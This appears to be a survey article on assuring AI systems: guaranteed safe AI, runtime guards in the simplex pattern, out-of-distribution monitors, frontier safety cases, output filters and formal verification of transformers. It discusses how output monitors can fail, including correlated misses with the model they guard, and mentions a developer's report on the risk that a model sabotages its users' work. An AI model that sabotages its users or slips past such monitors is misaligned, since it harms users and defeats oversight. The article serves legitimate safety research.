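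In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and wants tools that help people audit both. Ammann also accepts that finding an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and proposes training a second network to serve as a certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system runs, which shows that the system settles down. Finding one is hard, but checking it is much easier. This approach is promising for controllers, where engineers can say what "stable" means. It is less obvious what quantity should fall as a language model writes an answer.

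Another possibility is to replace the network with ordinary code. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, described what he called a toy example, in which an automated method extracted the algorithm from a trained network and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Those tasks presumably include answering open-ended questions about engines.

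### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach that checks a system's outputs against a mathematical description of their consequences. It has three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it doesn't. The system can act only on outputs that the verifier approves.

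One of their examples is a language model that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave equivalently and the new one to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. If the verifier accepts only translations with valid proofs, nobody has to analyse the model's weights or bound its error rate per token. Even if the model got half its translations wrong, the verifier would reject the wrong ones. This is the best answer so far to the problem of long outputs, but it works by relying less on the model, so it comes close to assuring the surrounding system instead.

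The proposal allows for different degrees of rigour. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, or a set of causal models that experts have fully audited. Verifiers fall into eleven levels, from those that give no quantitative guarantee to those that give a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three levels sufficient for strong guarantees.

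They acknowledge that a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice is a much harder case than code translation. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

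Even a good world model may be wrong occasionally. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so a plan proved safe over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 99 per cent over ten steps and 37 per cent over 1,000, the same figure as for the tokens. Shorter plans help only if something detects the world model's errors between plans. Otherwise, a hundred ten-step plans in a row would bring the guarantee back to 37 per cent.

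Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only faults in the code. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Developers of a chatbot that might spread misinformation would not know whose minds to model, since anybody might read or repeat its answer. Dickson also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof describes the system at the other end.

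Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Progress in automated proof supports the part about proving, but it is not evidence about modelling and specification, because proving a statement does not show that it describes the world correctly.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that models have far too many weights for formal tools to handle and that computers do not calculate with exact real numbers. These are good objections to verifying a large language model directly, but they do not apply to checking a translated program. His other objection does apply to guaranteed safe AI. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that it matches reality.

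Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that allows for every temperature below 50 would still hold. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

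Both points are correct, and they rebut the objection that the proposal requires perfect prediction. They help less with systems that converse with people. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce such a cautious model of human psychology. A model in which people may respond to advice in any way would be cautious enough, but almost no advice would be provably safe under it. A useful model has to exclude some responses, and someone must justify those exclusions.

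Research on learned world models does not yet remove this difficulty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a research vision in which agents learn to predict their surroundings while building a symbolic version that tools can analyse. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

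The most prominent attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind verifying "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from that work to proof tools.

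ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and now focuses on cybersecurity, where it has a strong precedent. In an earlier American project, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

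ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and they do not show that the original method failed. But they move the programme towards software, where even Dickson accepts that proofs are useful. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, could protect the airline's maintenance assistant from some intruders, but it would not stop the assistant from giving an engineer the wrong torque setting.

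## The case for assuring the surrounding system instead of the model

An ordinary program could catch the wrong torque setting if the airline made its assistant write every part number and torque value in a fixed format. The program would look up each part in the manual's table and withhold the answer if the torque value didn't match. Engineers can trace each line of such a program to a requirement, and the program works the same way whichever model wrote the answer. Supporters of the third position want safety to depend on components like this one, so that a large learned model can be wrong without anyone being harmed.

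### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the premise that engineers must, in addition to testing a critical component, know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Although engineers can know this about conventional software, nobody knows it about a large network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that engineers should treat the network as an untrusted black box and put guards around it that check its outputs during use. The system should have several layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

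In the later position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". "Safe AI" covers attempts to make the model itself trustworthy, which they think typically provide "little credible assurance". They also argue that engineers can work out how dependable a system must be only from its purpose.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, likewise want to certify the behaviour of the application. In one of their examples, an attacker uses a model's predictions to infer whose data it was trained on. The attack fails if the application returns only the predicted label, without any change to the model. But their scheme still includes checks of the training data, the training process and the model, so certifying the application does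 not have to mean ignoring what is inside it.

Engineers used components they could not verify long before neural networks. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that lets a surgical patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the rest of the system has to be safe whatever the patient does.

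In Sha's clearest illustration, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. A small verified program then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whichever fast program the engineers use, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

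Assuring the surrounding system is attractive for continual learners because the untrusted component can change every day without invalidating a safety argument that assumes nothing about it.

### The simplex pattern

A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering or braking command is right. The *simplex architecture* uses an easier check, which is whether the system can still be kept safe after carrying out the command. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

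The pattern has a complex controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module relies on a set of *recoverable states*. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), these are the states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Control proceeds in short cycles:

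1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state the system would reach by the end of the cycle if it obeyed.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system has settled.

In a car approaching a stationary obstacle, for example, the simple controller might only brake, at $a = 6$ metres per second squared, until the car stops. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which is 33.3 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). At that speed, a car 10 metres from the obstacle can no longer avoid a crash by braking. The switch therefore has to act at least 33.3 metres from the obstacle, while the car still looks safe.

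It also has to act before the last possible moment. Suppose a cycle lasts $T = 0.1$ seconds, during which the complex controller might accelerate at up to $b = 3$ metres per second squared. The brakes then take $\tau = 0.2$ seconds to respond, while the car holds its speed. With $v' = v + bT$ for the speed at the end of the cycle, the module may let the complex controller continue only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

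$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2 + v'\tau + \frac{v'^2}{2a}.$$

On a wet road, where the brakes might achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the distance is much longer:

| Speed | Braking distance alone, dry | Switching distance, dry | Switching distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 11.9 m | 20.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 40.4 m | 74.8 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75.0 m | 85.6 m | 162.1 m |

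If the car starts in a recoverable state, and the module allows only commands that lead to another one, the car never hits the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could be a frozen network, a language model or a system that retrains itself every night. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, consider it a major advantage that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. With a poor one, the module could prevent collisions with whatever is in front by braking hard every few seconds, but the car would be too uncomfortable to ride in.

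The proof depends on the numbers in the formula. If the module assumes a dry road but the road is wet, a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake 40.4 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 13 metres per second, or nearly 50 km/h. Always assuming a wet road avoids this collision, but it makes the simple controller intervene far too early on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the set of recoverable states limits safe switching.

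If the module hands control back as soon as the car is recoverable again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) solves this by keeping the simple controller active for a minimum time, long enough for the system to stabilise.

In the best-known success, the safety system replaced the commands of a human pilot rather than those of a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted a ground collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

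Engineers also need to trust the rest of the system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the decision module, that protection is lost. The backup, however, does not have to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

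The formula also works only if the module has detected the obstacle. A guard that keeps a drone inside a field needs only the drone's position, which a satellite receiver can supply, but one that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them, usually with a learned component. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that the accuracy of a picture of the world built this way cannot be assured. So even for a car, where the physics is simple, part of the safety claim can still depend on a classifier.

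### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is most likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* aims to identify such inputs during use, so that the system can do something safer than relying on the classifier's output.

A simple monitor for the runway detector could use the numbers $h_1, \dots, h_m$ that the network's last hidden layer produces for each picture. From the training pictures, developers calculate the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of each number. For a new picture, the monitor computes

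$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)^2}$$

and raises an alarm if $D$ is larger than it was for 99 per cent of a separate set of ordinary pictures. This sounds strict, but a five-minute approach at ten frames a second has 3,000 frames, so the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms on every ordinary approach. Developers could require several alarms in a row, or raise the threshold and miss more of the strange pictures.

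*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) is the most thorough review, from a safety engineer's point of view, of monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. It found that nobody had previously considered systematically how these monitors fit into safety engineering, and it identifies uses for them throughout development as well as in operation. It also shows that "unfamiliar" covers several different problems. For a network built to read European traffic signs, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough examples, because of how it was trained. A monitor that measures distance from the training data has a good chance of catching the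 Chinese sign, but it will probably miss the badly learned one because that sign resembles the training data.

In a safety case, the monitor supports the claim that the system will detect when it leaves its declared domain and respond safely. Without the monitor, that claim would be an assumption. Hodge and colleagues want the response planned before deployment, including the immediate action, how to assess the alarm and how to correct the problem. They also want the system to log violations that would invalidate the safety case.

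As a hypothetical example, suppose one approach in 1,000 takes place in conditions the developers did not foresee, and the detector fails on a tenth of those. That alone produces one failure in 10,000 approaches, which is all the detector's target allows. A monitor that catches nine in ten of these failures would reduce them to one in 100,000 approaches. But the developers have to justify the nine-in-ten figure, and they cannot draw a representative sample of conditions they did not foresee. They can test the monitor on fog, snow and foreign runway markings, but the results will only show how well it detects those conditions.

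### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to write safety cases for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each case should have a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and that companies and governments could both use these cases to make decisions. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) then wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The person writing the safety case lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and reports the model's results.

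Developers have since published reports with a similar structure. In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of people using it. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, based on evidence about the model's goals and abilities and on the company's safeguards.

Such arguments rely heavily on the model, which engineers should avoid doing according to the dependability argument. The University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to established safety engineering. Engineers using it make a case about the whole system in its setting, weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, and keep the effort in proportion to the risk.

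Some safety engineers object that frontier developers and regulators have adopted the form of a safety case without its standard of evidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) presented the practices of critical systems engineering to a conference of the UK's AI Safety Institute. In their 2025 paper, they write more bluntly that a threat to humanity's existence calls for "massive assurance" even if its probability is low, but that regulators give much of their attention to "trivial tests" and protections built into the models.

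The arithmetic of testing supports assuring the surrounding system instead of the model. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail. By the $3/n$ bound, this is consistent with a 0.3 per cent success rate. If people made ten million similar attempts, 30,000 might succeed. Real attackers would also learn from their failures, which independent tests do not reflect.

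Bloomfield and Rushby think existential threats are remote, a judgement that recent progress in AI has made harder to defend. Their criticism does not depend on this judgement, and it becomes more serious if the judgement is wrong.

Older industries have also produced safety cases that looked thorough but weren't. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Outsiders can find a weak step in a safety case only if the developer publishes enough of the evidence, and finding it helps only if somebody has the authority to reject the case.

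### A guard for conversation

The simplex pattern needs a safe fallback action and a boundary to monitor. A car can stop, and the formula determines when it should. A chat assistant can refuse to answer, which is often safe, but an engineer in the middle of an emergency repair or someone asking what to do about an overdose may be worse off without an answer. A conversation also has no measure like distance or speed that steadily approaches a limit as it becomes dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check when a general language model does office work. They add that the system's capabilities can cause harm even when nothing has failed.

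Their remedy is to build systems with a definite purpose, which often restores the missing pieces. The maintenance assistant can fall back on showing the relevant page of the manual. A travel-booking assistant can have a spending limit set in ordinary code and a rule that a person confirms anything irreversible. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar approach for vehicles and robots. The large model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it does not control the machine directly. The components that use its output must be able to accept "unknown" as an answer. These measures work best when text leads to an action, and they do little to prevent harm caused by the words of a conversation.

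The guard on a language model's output is usually another learned model. *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* (Walker, Rothon and colleagues, 2024) presents one for an assistant that recommends repairs at offshore wind farms. The monitor converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and filters out answers that are too close to a set of unsafe concepts. A second layer looks for invented procedures by comparing the answer with other randomly generated sentences. The weak point is probably how the monitor measures closeness. "Isolate the turbine, then open the panel" and "open the panel, then isolate the turbine" contain the same words and may have very similar embeddings, but only the second is likely to get a technician electrocuted.

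A filter that sorts answers into "allow" and "block" is a fixed classifier, so all the methods for fixed classifiers apply to it, with the same limits. This is still progress, because testers can count the filter's mistakes, as they can for the model that sorts defect reports, and researchers can supply certificates for some text filters. The filter's developers can also keep it frozen while the model behind it changes.

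But a frozen filter's measured error rate may not hold when the model changes. The rate is an average over the answers that testers gave the filter, and a new model may write different ones. The proof for the braking car, by contrast, covers every command that any controller could issue. When the untrusted part changes, engineers can therefore avoid repeating their work only if the guard has a proof for all inputs, as the sorting check does.

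The model and the filter may also fail on the same answers. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 questions and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If these failures were independent, one question in 100,000 would lead to a harmful answer that got through. Now suppose a tenth of the harmful answers repeat an error in a document from which both systems learned, and the filter misses all of those. The overall miss rate is then

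$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109,$$

and a harmful answer gets through about once in 9,200 questions, nearly eleven times as often.

To avoid assuming independence, testers can measure the filter on harmful answers that this model gives in ordinary use. To support a miss rate of one in 100, the filter would have to catch all of about 300 such answers. If the model gives one harmful answer per 1,000 questions, testers would have to judge about 300,000 answers to find those 300. They would need to judge just as many to test the complete system directly against a target of one in 100,000. They could collect harmful answers faster by provoking them, but provoked answers may be easier to recognise than the mistakes the model makes in ordinary use.

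Bloomfield and Rushby reply that checkers should differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable. An engineer who works on telecommunications infrastructure, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), applies the same idea to code, arguing that separate AI systems should generate the product and its guardrails, much as companies keep developers and testers apart. This should help, but two language models from different companies may have been trained on many of the same web pages. A checker that isn't a language model is more convincing. The torque table, for example, shares no training data with the assistant, and the assistant's output cannot change its values.

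However, such checks cover only what someone can write down. The table will block "90 newton metres" where the manual specifies 60. If the assistant gives the right torque but forgets to tell the engineer to replace a worn bolt first, only the filter could catch the omission.

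## Whether proofs can reach transformers

Extending verification to language models requires tools that can handle attention, the operation that most distinguishes transformers from the image networks those tools handle best. In 2026 researchers found ways to bound attention more tightly, though only for small models. Others have tried to avoid bounding it.

### Why attention is harder than a ReLU

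An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To work out how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, it multiplies each entry of $i$'s query by the matching entry of $j$'s key, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is a score. The *softmax* function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}},$$

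which are positive and add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values with these weights.

The first difficulty is that both factors of each product in an attention score depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a fixed weight, so linear bounds stay linear. Suppose a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie in [0, 1]. The tightest linear upper bounds on their product are $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. The gap is largest at $q = k = 0.5$, where both bounds give 0.5 but the product is 0.25. Cutting both ranges in half reduces the largest gap from 0.25 to 0.0625. Further cuts shrink it but never eliminate it, because the surface is curved everywhere. A ReLU is linear on either side of its bend, so a single cut there eliminates the gap.

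The number of products is also large. With 20 tokens and 512 numbers in each list, computing the scores in one layer takes 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 products, and multiplying the weights by the values takes another 204,800. Doubling the length of the text quadruples both figures.

The softmax makes every attention weight depend on every score. If two tokens have scores in [1, 2] and [0, 1], the first weight ranges from 0.50, when both scores are 1, to 0.88, when they are 2 and 0. The second weight therefore lies in [0.12, 0.50]. If both tokens have a value of 1, the output is exactly 1 whatever the scores are, because the weights add up to one. But a tool that treats the weights as independent adds their minimums and maximums separately, which gives an output range of [0.62, 1.38]. Interval bound propagation makes the same kind of mistake with ReLUs, and in a transformer's attention it can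 happen at every token in every layer.

Most transformers also use *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. This division can make a bound much looser. If the numerator lies in [1, 2] and the tool can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, its bound on the result runs from 1 to 20.

Each layer starts from the ranges the previous layer produced, so the looseness compounds. If every layer doubled the width of the ranges, six layers would widen them by a factor of 64, and 100 layers by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

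### Tighter bounds on small models

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first algorithm for verifying that a transformer is robust. The algorithm bounds each product between two planes. It splits the softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and further products, and bounds each part separately. On sentiment classifiers, its bounds were significantly tighter than those from interval bound propagation. But bounding the softmax in parts loses some of the connection between the attention weights.

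Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a way to solve the softmax step exactly. When a linear-relaxation tool reaches this step, it has a range for each token's score and a number $c_j$ for the effect on the margin of attending to that token. It needs the minimum of $\sum_j a_j c_j$, which is an average of the $c_j$ weighted by attention. Raising a token's score pulls this average towards that token's $c_j$, so the average is lowest when each score is at the top of its range if the token's $c_j$ is below that lowest average, and at the bottom if it is above. After sorting the tokens by $c_j$, the tool only has to find where to switch from top to bottom. With 49 tokens, it has to try 50 places instead of $2^{49}$ combinations.

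In the two-token example with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$, the three candidates give 1.54, 1.24 and 1.54, so the minimum is 1.24. Treating the weights as independent would give 0.86. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1, all three candidates give exactly 1.

The experiments used single attention blocks that classify small images split into patches, each treated as a token. The baseline was CROWN, a linear-relaxation method that the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on.

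| Task | Largest change per pixel | Verified by CROWN | Verified with exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten handwritten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten kinds of clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Greyscale photographs in ten classes, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

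The percentages for digits count only pictures that the network classifies correctly. Those for clothing and photographs count all pictures, and the networks correctly classify 71 per cent of the clothing pictures and 35 per cent of the photographs. A full block adds the ordinary layers that follow attention in a transformer, and for these the tool takes the better of the two bounds. The stated layer widths imply that a full block has only about 10,000 to 20,000 parameters.

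The improvement is large on the easiest task, but most pictures remain unproved once there are ten classes or a full block. On a full block trained on digits, the combined method took 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 0.1 for CROWN alone, so speed is not the problem. The softmax step accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the 1.1 seconds. On 24 small artificial problems with four tokens, the exact softmax verified 62.5 per cent in 0.03 seconds each, while branch and bound verified 50 per cent and took over four minutes each on average. On another type of block, however, CROWN with optimised slopes verified 41 per cent and the exact softmax 34 per cent.

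Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so better programming, by people or by AI, cannot improve this step. Further progress requires using information that the tool discards earlier, such as which combinations of scores can occur.

A longer sequence does not necessarily make proof harder. In a test on artificial problems, the share verified fell from 18 per cent with four tokens to zero with 32 or more, but most of the decline came from the problems themselves, which left less margin to prove. The smallest margin that an attack could find fell from an average of 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the gap between that margin and the proved bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54. On handwritten digits, the model with 49 tokens was easier to verify than the one with 16.

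Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, worked on the products instead. When $q$ and $k$ lie in [0, 1], the plane that Shi and colleagues chose amounts to always using $qk \le q$, even where $qk \le k$ would be tighter. The lower of the two is not a plane, but it can be written as $q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k)$. Verification tools already know how to put a line with slope $\alpha$ below a ReLU, and doing so here gives

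$$qk \le (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha k$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The tool can then search for the best $\alpha$ for each product, much as α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes in an image network.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify film reviews or Yelp reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Eight have between one and six layers and represent each token with 512 numbers. The other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The perturbation changes the numbers in one word's embedding by a total of at most $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues report the largest $\varepsilon$ that each method can verify, over 1,400 tasks, rather than the share of reviews verified at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

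For a one-layer transformer, the new method did about as well on film reviews as that of Shi and colleagues. For six layers, it verified an $\varepsilon$ up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The search took 974 seconds on average for the six-layer model of film reviews, compared with 11 for the older method, on two graphics processors. A quicker version that sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a simple rule took 13 seconds and verified an $\varepsilon$ up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's.

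These multiples are the best cases. In a separate comparison at a fixed $\varepsilon$ on a three-layer model, the search improved the proved margin by an average of only 0.5 per cent, or 1.6 per cent when combined with an improved softmax bound from earlier work. A larger $\varepsilon$ may also be less useful than it seems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few other meaningful words. A proof about that region could therefore cover none of the word's synonyms.

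The blocks in Rezazadeh and Davoodi's experiments have no layer normalisation, and Liu and colleagues kept the subtraction of the mean but left out the division by the standard deviation. As with the competition's simplified vision transformers, the proofs do not apply to models with standard layer normalisation.

Another option is to design attention that is easier to analyse. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replaced the softmax with *sparsemax*, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Finding the exact limit of a model's robustness then became a standard kind of optimisation problem. They applied this to lane departure warnings and found, to their surprise, that transformers were not necessarily more robust than conventional networks. Sparsemax is an option for a manufacturer designing a small vehicle component, but not for an airline that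 buys a finished language model.

### What the complexity results rule out

Some theorems seem to show that verifying transformers is impossible. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole text and either accept or reject it. The question is whether a program can determine, for any such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. Many verification questions have this form. If "accept" means that a text breaks a required property, finding that the transformer accepts no text proves the property.

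The answer depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic:

| Length of text | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard if the model may encode positions in any way |
| At most $n$ tokens | Any that a computer can carry out | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how $n$ is written |

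"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every transformer of that kind. NEXPTIME is a class of problems for which checking a proposed solution may take time exponential in the size of the problem. In the last row, the problem is NP-complete if the length $n$ is written as a row of $n$ marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, because a few binary digits can represent a very large number. Both results assume that the family of transformers includes those used in the undecidability proof.

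That proof uses a tiling puzzle, which gives a set of tile types, rules for which types may be neighbours, and the types of the first and last tile. The task is to decide whether some triangular floor, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, satisfies the rules. No program can do this for every set of tiles. Sälzer and colleagues wrote a floor as a text, one row after another, and built a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the valid floors. One attention head attends to the next tile to check horizontal neighbours, and another attends ahead by the length of a row to check vertical neighbours. A program that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text could therefore solve every tiling puzzle, so no such program exists.

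The undecidability results don't apply to a deployed model, because it uses a fixed number of bits and has a maximum context length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens of text, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs. A program could in principle run the model on all of them and settle any question about its answers. Nobody could ever finish this check, so the obstacle for one finite model is the amount of computation required.

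The hardness results do not establish how much computation is needed to verify a particular model. Like the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, they concern the worst case, and some transformers are easy to verify. For example, a transformer whose last layer multiplies everything by zero produces the same output for every text of any length, which can be proved in one line. The theorems also apply only to methods that must always reach an answer. A method that can stop without one, as every tool based on relaxation can, may still prove many properties.

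The proofs also rely on *hardmax* attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same results hold for softmax. Later work, cited in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026), has shown that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they may write out intermediate steps. Many questions about such a model are undecidable if it has unlimited room for these steps, but real models have limited room.

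### Automata, programs and explanations

If the bounds are too loose, researchers can try to prove something about a simpler description of the transformer. This helps only if they can also show that the description matches the model.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) aims to convert transformers into *weighted automata*, machines that have a finite number of states and read a text one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results for all paths. Computer scientists have known for decades how to compare and analyse these machines.

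To build one, Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of the same $r$ basic rows, an automaton with $r$ states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the table, with an error that depends on what the basic rows miss.

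The method's weak point is the size of its table. The table has 2,047 rows for two symbols and beginnings of up to ten symbols, which is easy to handle. It grows to about $10^{10}$ rows and as many columns for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even if beginnings are only two tokens long. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not tried the method on a real transformer. Their construction also covers only one layer.

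Jiang and colleagues instead start from programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn from short texts and still perform on longer ones. For example, a C-RASP program for checking brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

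Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. These can prove that two programs agree on texts of every length, or find a text on which they differ. In one experiment, the researchers searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one, and found one within the 300-second limit for 15 of 18 benchmark tasks. The checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each task.

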